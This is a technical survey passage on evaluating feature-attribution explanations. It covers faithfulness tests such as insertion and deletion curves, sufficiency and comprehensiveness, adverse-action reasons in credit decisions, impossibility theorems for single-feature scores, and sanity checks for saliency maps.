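Both depend on how many words $R$ contains. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average that human annotators marked in the same dataset, so human judgement still affects the results through the length. Alternatively, they average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. They say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

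Petsiuk and colleagues go through the whole ranking instead of stopping at one length. They propose the deletion and insertion tests that Kechyn applied to the sales forecaster, and plot the output of each test as a curve. If $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring of $d$ features, the areas under the curves are

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v(N \setminus S_{k-1}) + v(N \setminus S_k)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v(S_{k-1}) + v(S_k)}{2}.$$

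If a ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked features first makes the model's output fall sharply at the start, so the area under the deletion curve is small. Inserting those features first makes the output rise early, so the area under the insertion curve is large.

The insertion and deletion curves in *RISE* use different neutral values. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because adding pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a grey background may look like a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that the shape of the heat map also affects the scores, since deletion favours sharply peaked maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones. It recommends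 deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original.

When a model predicts a quantity, such as a price, there is no predicted class whose probability should fall, so the evaluator must also decide whether a rise in the output counts for or against the explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) studies deletion and insertion curves in this setting.

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

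Let $f$ be the average of ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) and ($x_3$ AND $x_4$), with a baseline of zero. All four inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Suppose one explanation selects $x_1$ and another selects $x_3$.

| Selected set | Output with only this set | Output without it | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

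The set $\{x_1\}$ is the better explanation by sufficiency, while $\{x_3\}$ is better by comprehensiveness, and both scores are correct. On its own, $x_1$ produces half of the output, but removing it changes nothing because $x_2$ is still present. Although $x_3$ produces nothing on its own, removing it halves the output.

The insertion and deletion curves also rank feature orders oppositely for this model. The order $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ has an insertion area of 0.625, and the order $x_3, x_1, x_2, x_4$ has 0.375. Their deletion areas are also 0.625 and 0.375, respectively. A larger area is better for insertion and a smaller one is better for deletion, so the first order is better on insertion and the second on deletion. This happens because the output rises fastest when one OR input and both AND inputs are added first, but falls fastest when one AND input and both OR inputs are removed first.

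Such reversals also occur with trained networks. DeYoung and colleagues found that, for movie reviews, the gradient did better than attention weights on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse a ranking made by either of the others. They construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For infidelity, they remove one input at a time. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they select the two highest-scoring inputs.

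| Scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores in the top row give the exact effect of removing each input on its own, but they come last on both of the other tests. This is because the inputs interact in the model, so the two with the largest individual effects are not the pair that matters most, whether one keeps the pair or removes it.

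### An incomplete definition or bad measurement

Shanklin and colleagues break each test into three choices and write it as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

For an explanation $e$, the distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs $x'$ on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule $\ell$ turns the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ into a mark for the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the marks. The researchers reconstruct eight published tests in this form, reversing signs where necessary so that higher is always better. Six of them are:

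| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Subtract a random change | Minus the squared error of the predicted drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace a random set of fixed size | The drop, paired with the set's summed scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected set | $f(x) - f(x')$ | One comparison only |
| Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to the top features | $\lvert f(x) - f(x') \rvert$ | Average |
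| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected set | $f(x') - f(x)$ | One comparison only |
| Insertion curve | Restore the top features in stages | $f(x')$ | Average |

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output drops when the selected features are removed, while the prediction gap measures how far it moves in either direction. In the model $3x_1 - 3x_2$, removing $x_2$ raises the output by 3, so an explanation that selects $x_2$ scores −3 on comprehensiveness, but a test based on absolute changes would count the same change in its favour.

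Tests of faithfulness may differ because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do of fairness or privacy, because they share one idea that leaves details open, or because they measure the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue mainly for the second explanation. Every test in their table judges an explanation by the model's outputs, so the standard of accuracy is the same, but the tests check different claims. A heat map can mean that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, that the prediction needs them, or that the output will change by stated amounts. On this view, no test is the correct one in general, and testers have to justify their choice by what people will use the explanation for.

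In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They look at systems in which one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, since the predictor received nothing else, but a reader may still take them to mean something false about how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require an explanation to be true as its readers will understand it.

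Shanklin and colleagues' argument has a gap, though. All the tests in their framework share a standard because the framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. They mention a rival conception, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation actually uses it, but they do not reconstruct any test based on it. This matters for built-in weights. If two networks give the same output for every input, all eight tests must produce the same result for a set of scores on either network, even if the scores are terms in one network's sum and appear nowhere in the other. The premise behind this, which Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier paper lists as an assumption, is that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

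Other researchers attribute more of the disagreement to bad measurement. Removing words leaves broken text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the text is broken rather than because those words mattered. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the problem with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two scores. Filling the gaps with words from other reviews gives 0.61, which preserves 39%.

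To interpret such figures, they compare the selected words with 50 random selections of the same size. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" scored higher than 92% of the random selections under deletion and 68% under replacement. Without this comparison, almost any explanation can look good on a test. In one reported case, an explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but scored higher than only 19% of random selections, so removing nearly anything would have had the same effect.

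That is a failure of measurement on any reading of faithfulness. But measurement error can't explain everything, because the reversal between $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ involves no sampling and would remain if all sixteen possible inputs were equally common in the training data. Correcting a measurement can also change what it measures. Basu and Chakraborty discuss a method that trains the model further until it handles altered inputs, and they object that the results then describe a different model from the one in use. Shanklin and colleagues concede that choosing a neutral value may be a matter of definition in one setting and of measurement in another.

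### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice that states the principal reasons or the applicant's right to request them. In *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the rule, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require any particular method of selecting them. Shanklin and colleagues read the rule as legally requiring faithfulness and use it to try out their framework. They say the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and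 to help applicants improve their records or correct errors.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to select the reasons for refusing credit when a model predicts the probability $p$ of default. The method compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference between their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, among the factors. When the formula leaves a factor out, that factor takes the reference applicant's value. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares.

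The researchers demonstrate this on simulated records of 50,000 customers, with ten predictors and a cutoff of 25%. One refused applicant has a predicted default probability of 85.8%. When every predictor gets its own score, the two largest shares go to the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31%) and the total amount overdue (29%), so a notice with two reasons would give much the same reason twice. Nair and colleagues therefore also score strongly correlated predictors as groups. Overdue payments then get 76%, the age of the applicant's credit history gets 30%, and the rest get small negative shares, so the notice can give two distinct reasons. But a group can be too broad for a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large share for revolving credit does not show whether the problem is high utilisation (the fraction of available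 credit in use), a high balance or a low limit.

Shanklin and colleagues show that selecting the largest shares is equivalent to maximising a kind of faithfulness correlation. Draw a random set $D$ of factors, with the weighting that yields Shapley values, and give the applicant the reference values for them. Let $s$ be the log-odds, $x^{\setminus D}$ the altered application and $R$ the set of $k$ factors that the notice names. The notice's score is

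$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|R \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall more when $D$ contains more of the named factors. This criterion makes explicit the choice of reference applicant and the weighting of the sets. The researchers examine both choices and leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for later work.

They conclude that the setting supports a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short of that standard. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their demonstration uses the 75th percentile of each predictor, which gives a default probability of only 1.6%. Another of their refused applicants has a default probability of 29.4%. The log-odds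 are −4.12 for the reference, −1.10 at the cutoff and −0.88 for this applicant. The procedure thus divides up a difference of 3.24, although the applicant missed approval by 0.22. More than nine tenths of the difference explained in the notice is between a very safe customer and one who would barely pass.

The legal support for a reference near the cutoff is weaker than the practical case for it. One of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant with people who passed at or just above the minimum score, but the other uses the average of all applicants. Many different profiles also score just above the cutoff, and the nearest one differs between applicants. Nair and colleagues worry that this would be hard to explain to customers.

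How scores should treat interactions between features remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, giving short history and high utilisation a score of 2 each, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would give missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

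Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor's score reflects it, as in the OR model.

The CFPB's example methods both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score for that factor. This assumes a scorecard, in which each factor has its own points and the total is their sum. A scorecard has no interactions between factors, so for a given reference the Shapley share and the removal effect are equal. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another basis for choosing between the Shapley and removal rankings.

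## Proofs that one score per feature is not enough

In the AND model, no pair of scores can match the effects of removing the first input, removing the second and removing both. You et al. use such mismatches to prove that, for some functions, any set of single-feature scores must be wrong for at least one group of features. Two other papers prove different negative results. Bilodeau, Jaques et al. (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider what one can learn from scores about small changes to an input. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings that are supposed to stay the same after retraining.

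### Insertion and deletion error

Suppose an explanation gives each group $G_i$ a score $\alpha_i$. A group can be a single feature, and groups may overlap. As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Insertion error starts from the baseline, restores the features in $S$, and compares the rise in the output with the summed scores of all groups that are now fully present:

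$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \,\Big|.$$

Deletion error starts from the full input, removes the features in $S$, and compares the drop in the output with the summed scores of all groups that have lost at least one member:

$$\mathrm{DelErr}(S) = \Big|\, v(N) - v(N \setminus S) - \sum_{G_i \cap S \neq \varnothing} \alpha_i \,\Big|.$$

The total error is the sum over all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. These errors depend on the sizes of the scores, as infidelity does, while insertion and deletion curves use only their order. You et al. use a baseline of zero and compare the contributions inside a self-attributing network with a target function that the network should learn. The formulas apply equally well to a comparison of post-hoc scores with the model they describe.

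The function $f = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ has Shapley values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, because Shapley values split the credit for each product equally between its two features. The table compares them with the best possible scores for single features, which are 0, 1 and 0, and with scores of 1 for each of the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Each cell gives the predicted rise in the output, with the error in parentheses.

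| Features restored | Actual rise | Shapley values | Best single-feature scores | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 (0.5) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1.5 (0.5) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (0) |
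| Total error | | 4 | 2 | 0 |

No set of single-feature scores can have a total error below 2. The correct predictions are 0 for restoring $\{2\}$, 0 for restoring $\{1,3\}$, and 2 for restoring all three features. But the scores' predictions for $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ always sum to their prediction for all three features, so the errors on these three subsets must total at least 2.

The scores with the smallest error are not an attractive explanation. They are zero for $x_1$ and $x_3$, although removing either one halves the output, and they add up to 1 when the output is 2. Scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 4, the same as the Shapley values. Deletion error is smallest, with a total of 2, when every feature scores 1. Each of these two best sets of scores has a total error of 8 on the measure where the other is best.

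The groups succeed because the counting rule matches how $x_1x_2$ changes. The score of $\{1,2\}$ counts towards an insertion only when both features are present, which is when $x_1x_2$ becomes 1. It counts towards a deletion as soon as either feature is missing, which is when $x_1x_2$ drops to 0.

### The lower bound for single features

You and colleagues extend the example to $d$ features divided into three equal sets, $A$, $B$ and $C$:

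$$p(x) = \prod_{i \in A \cup B} x_i + \prod_{j \in B \cup C} x_j.$$

With every feature at 1, the output $c_S = v(S)$ is 0, 1 or 2. The best scores minimise $\sum_S |c_S - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i|$. This is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that comes with a companion problem, its dual, whose solutions are lower bounds on the original. Here, a solution of the dual assigns each subset a multiplier $\lambda_S$ between −1 and 1. For every feature, the multipliers of the subsets that contain it must add up to zero. Then, for any scores at all,

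$$\sum_S \Big| c_S - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big| \;\geq\; \sum_S \lambda_S \Big( c_S - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big) = \sum_S \lambda_S c_S,$$

because the scores cancel. The argument for three features is the case with a multiplier of 1 for $\{1,2,3\}$, −1 for $\{2\}$ and for $\{1,3\}$, and 0 for the rest.

The theorem shows that every valid choice of multipliers gives a lower bound. It doesn't determine how large that bound is, since setting all the multipliers to zero is valid and gives a bound of zero. A numerical solver computes the actual sizes.

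A second theorem of the same form covers deletion error for the product of all $d$ features. Deletion is hard for this product because removing one or more features always lowers the output by exactly 1. Insertion is easy, since scoring every feature zero is wrong only when the whole input is restored.

You et al. solved both problems for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results. The exponent rises by 0.665 per feature for deletion error on the product and by 0.198 for insertion error on the sum of two products. They conjecture that this growth continues beyond 20 features. An earlier post on their blog, DebugML, presented exponential error as part of the theorem.

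For the product, a short calculation settles the matter. The features are interchangeable, so equal scores do as well as any others. If $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ for each feature is optimal, and the total deletion error is

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1,$$

which is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. The total does grow exponentially.

### What the growth shows

Each added feature doubles the number of subsets in the total but multiplies the fitted error for the product by only $e^{0.665}$, or about 1.94. The average error per subset therefore falls, from 0.31 with four features to 0.18 with twenty.

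For the sum of two products, the average error per subset falls much faster. Scoring every feature zero is wrong only on subsets that contain every feature in at least one product, and its total insertion error is $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$. With 18 features, that is 128 spread over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset. So the exponential growth in total error is not evidence that single-feature scores become worse for a typical subset as the number of features grows.

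A defender of the result can reply that typical subsets are the wrong test. Nearly all of them leave both products incomplete, so the output is zero and a score of zero is trivially right. The errors occur on the subsets where the interaction takes effect, and there the all-zero explanation misses the entire output.

The six-feature case, $x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_3x_4x_5x_6$, supports this reply. All-zero scores have a total insertion error of 8, and no other single-feature scores do better. (Seven subsets have a non-zero output. We can split each into two parts with zero output, using fourteen different parts, and then apply the argument about $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ seven times.) By this measure, the best explanation of a function that depends on all six features is that none of them matters. This is a good reason to think that one number per feature is the wrong form of explanation for such a function,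 and also a reason not to choose between explanations by their total insertion error.

The error arises because the features interact in the function. You et al. describe the problem as one of correlated features, but the calculation involves a single input and no dataset, so the features could be statistically independent.

They also conclude that networks with one term per feature cannot model even simple polynomials. This is true if each feature's contribution depends on that feature alone, since no sum of single-feature functions equals $x_1x_2$. But their definition of a self-attributing network is broader, because it lets the aggregation weights depend on the whole input. Such a network could model a polynomial $p$ exactly by giving the first feature a weight of $p(x)$ and a prediction of 1, and giving every other feature a weight of zero. Its insertion error would still be at least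 as large as the bound, so the bound limits what the contributions can mean but not the network's accuracy.

### Enough groups for zero error

You et al. prove that for any polynomial with $m$ terms, at most $m$ groups of features are enough to bring both insertion error and deletion error to zero. Each group consists of the features in one term, and its score is the value of that term. Terms that use the same features, such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, count as one term.

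The proof adds one term at a time. With a baseline of zero, a term is zero if any of its features is missing. Restoring $S$ therefore brings the term back only if $S$ contains the term's whole group, and insertion error includes the group's score only in that case. Deleting $S$ removes the term if $S$ contains any member of the group, and deletion error includes the score in that case. Each new term changes the output and the prediction by the same amount, so the error stays at zero.

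This is partly to be expected. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that a network's output on any masked input is the sum of the effects of all feature sets in the unmasked part. Au and colleagues break an output into these same effects. If every set with a non-zero effect becomes a group, the insertion error is therefore zero for any model. How many groups that takes remains an open question, and the number can be as high as $2^d - 1$ for $d$ features.

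A simple function can need scores for a great many groups of features. The OR of two features, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, needs three groups, with scores of 1, 1 and −1. The OR of 20 features needs 1,048,575, because its polynomial has a term for every non-empty subset. The number of groups also depends on the baseline. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ needs one group if the baseline is zero, but it needs seven if the features go from a baseline of 1 to a value of 2, because every non-empty subset then has its own effect.

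Real networks may need only a few interactions. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a small number of interactions closely match a trained network's output on all $2^n$ masked versions of an input with $n$ parts. It allows OR interactions as well as AND interactions, so an OR of many features can count as one interaction. But checking every masked version is feasible only when $n$ is small, far smaller than the number of pixels in a photograph.

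The theorem also assumes that the right groups have been found. If the groups for $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, the smallest possible insertion error is 2, no better than with single features. You and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned groups, or too few of them, leave errors. Their method learns its groups from the prediction task, with at most 20 groups in the experiments. The theorem does not show that this training will find the groups in the polynomial, and for a photograph classifier there is no known polynomial to compare the learned groups with.

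### Scores and small changes to an input

People often use attribution scores to answer questions about nearby inputs. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. A positive score seems to mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero that the feature makes no difference.

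Neither inference is safe, even with a single feature. Three functions, evaluated at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, illustrate this. Completeness alone determines the score, which must equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function | Score at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 |
| $5 - 9x$ up to ½, then $x$ | −4 | 1 |

The first two functions have the same score, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third are identical from ½ upwards, yet their scores have opposite signs. A complete score depends on what the function does at the baseline, which can be far from the input being explained.

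Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any number of features and to every attribution method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get by itself. The marginal version of SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients for suitably smooth models.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood being asked about. If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, can do this.

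Under these conditions, for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, the class contains one model with each behaviour and the same score for both. Now suppose someone uses a rule that looks at the scores and decides between the two behaviours. Let its specificity be the worst-case probability of correctly recognising the first, and its sensitivity the worst-case probability of correctly recognising the second. Then

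$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores meets the bound exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for sets of features, so looking at several scores at once does not help.

This worst-case result shows that the class contains misleading models, but training might seldom produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they consider the simple models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a baseline for which $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1. A complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope for more than a quarter of these models.

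They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output responded. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing at predicting the direction of the response and identifying features with an unusually large effect. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. The image tests changed single pixels, so they are weak evidence about scores for larger patches.

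The gradient does well on this kind of question because it measures local change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always separates features with a small local effect from those with a larger one, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, and the user may not know this size. Günther, Szabados and colleagues examine this dependence in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They start from the functions that a user considers possible and keep those that agree with the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out enough of these functions that the rest can produce fewer patterns of labels on some random samples of other inputs.

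By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple, which means a function with small slopes and little curvature for the gradient and a shallow tree for SHAP. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from applying local explanations to arbitrarily complex models, not from the design of particular methods. If so, a guarantee about the model's smoothness or depth, supplied along with the score, would help more than another scoring formula.

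Another remedy is to run the model on nearby inputs instead of using a score. To test whether a feature matters within a certain range, Bilodeau and colleagues draw random values from that range and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen threshold. This test has no false positives, but it could miss a sufficiently narrow spike between the sampled points, so it needs a limit on how fast the output can change.

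Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, the range is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.01. By their formula, five runs of the model have about a 92% chance of detecting a sensitive feature. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works better for testing a few specific features than for a general search for the features that matter.

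You et al. contrast their theorem with this one, which they describe as a result about highly complex models that offers no clear way forward. Both descriptions are unfair, because the functions in the table above have at most two straight pieces, and querying the model is a way forward, though it takes a lot of computation.

### Rankings that should survive retraining

Caraker and colleagues start from a different problem, which arises when two features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. In lending data, for example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are often collinear. Training the same type of model twice with different random seeds can produce two equally accurate models that rely on different features in the pair. An importance ranking may then put income first for one model and the debt-to-income ratio first for the other.

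They consider three properties of a ranking. It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. Completeness here is unrelated to the earlier sense, in which scores add up.

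The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two possible models score some pair of features in opposite orders. For the proof, suppose the two features are income and the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first even for the model that scores the debt ratio higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

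Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The checked theorem assumes that the two disagreeing models exist and needs no further axioms, so collinearity is only a reason to expect such models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary random training will always produce them, but they describe a step in that argument as informal.

A survey of 77 public datasets shows that such models are common in practice. On each dataset, the researchers trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models that differed only in random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in the opposite order from the majority in more than a tenth of the models.

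Stability across retrained models is an additional requirement beyond faithfulness to one model. If one lender's model relies on income and another's relies on the debt ratio, correct explanations of the two models will differ. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the set of near-equivalent models and that a single deployed model has a reproducible ranking. An applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the model that was used, regardless of what a retrained one would have done. Instability becomes a problem when someone reads the ranking as a fact about credit risk, or when an auditor retrains the model and expects the same ranking.

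The theorem also takes the importance scores as given. A ranking counts as faithful if it agrees with those scores, so sorting features by score always produces a faithful ranking, even if the scores misdescribe the model in every way that insertion and deletion error could detect.

To address this, the researchers average the scores over many trained models and report a tie when the average does not separate two features. In simulated data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%. The average describes the whole set of models and may not match any one of them. For example, if half the models use only income and the other half use only the debt ratio, the average ranks the two equally, although no model does. Scoring the two features as one group would avoid ranking them and could be done for a single model.

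### What the three results assume

| | Insertion and deletion bounds | Theorem on local behaviour | Theorem on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One function whose features interact | A flexible class of models | Several models that score a pair in opposite orders |
| Data | None | A baseline with weight away from the input | Collinear features, as the usual cause of the disagreement |
| Scores | Any one number per feature | Complete and linear | Any importance score |
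| What fails | Predicting the effect of every insertion or deletion | Inferring the response to small changes | Using one strict ranking for all the models |
| Way out | Groups that match the interactions | Querying the model, or knowing that it is simple | Allowing ties, or explaining each model separately |

None of the three implies another. For a linear model, single-feature scores can have zero insertion and deletion error and the gradient is exact, but retraining on two near-identical columns may still move the weight from one to the other. Single-feature scores fail for a product of independent features even if the model is never retrained. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives a related example, in which the model is a product of $d$ independent features that average zero, and each feature gets a Shapley value of $f(x)/d$ however large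 or small its own value is.

The theorem on local behaviour is about what attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, fail to reveal. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as a proof that no method can have both properties.

Features can interact without being correlated, and vice versa, so the groups that give zero insertion error can differ from those that keep a ranking stable. Zero insertion error also doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes in a feature. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, replace $x_2$ with $3x_2 - 2x_2^2$, which is also 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The new function has the same output as the old one on all eight subsets, so the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ again score 1 each with no error of either kind. But raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the old function's output from 2 to 2.2 and lowers the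 new one's to 1.76.

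## Experiments that test standard attribution scores

The proofs show that for some functions, no set of single-feature scores can be faithful, but they don't show how the standard scores behave on trained networks. Nobody knows the correct scores for those networks, so experimenters design tests in which they already know one fact about the model, for example that it has learned nothing, or that it could only have succeeded by detecting a watermark. They then check whether the scores fit that fact.

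### Heat maps that ignore the model

An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using a classifier. Its output can still look like a convincing explanation of one, because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular heat maps depend on the model any more than an edge detector does. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, recomputed the heat map for the same picture and compared the two maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change.

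The researchers randomised each network's layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input. One network classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and smaller ones classified handwritten digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as the calculation passes back through the ReLU units, gave the same maps however much of the network was randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map.

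With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The shape stays visible because the formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If a digit has a black background and the baseline is black, every background pixel scores zero in any model, so the digit always stands out. Those zeros are correct, since replacing black with black changes nothing, but they give no evidence about what the network learned.

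In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, but their Guided Backprop maps still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Later work made both passing and failing these tests harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its picture, so maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it for good reason. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image placed an object from one set of classes, such as an espresso, beside an object from another set, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the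 trained network but both objects for a random one, so it does depend on the model in some tasks. This doesn't change its failure on ordinary photographs, where its maps did not distinguish a trained network from a random one.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that faithful maps should often stay similar when a network's top layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of water, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map will leave the water blank before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. When the researchers randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original outputs.

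They also prove that noise does very well on the test. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, which brings the factor close to zero if $C$ is small. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore seem highly sensitive to the model. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success may have this cause.

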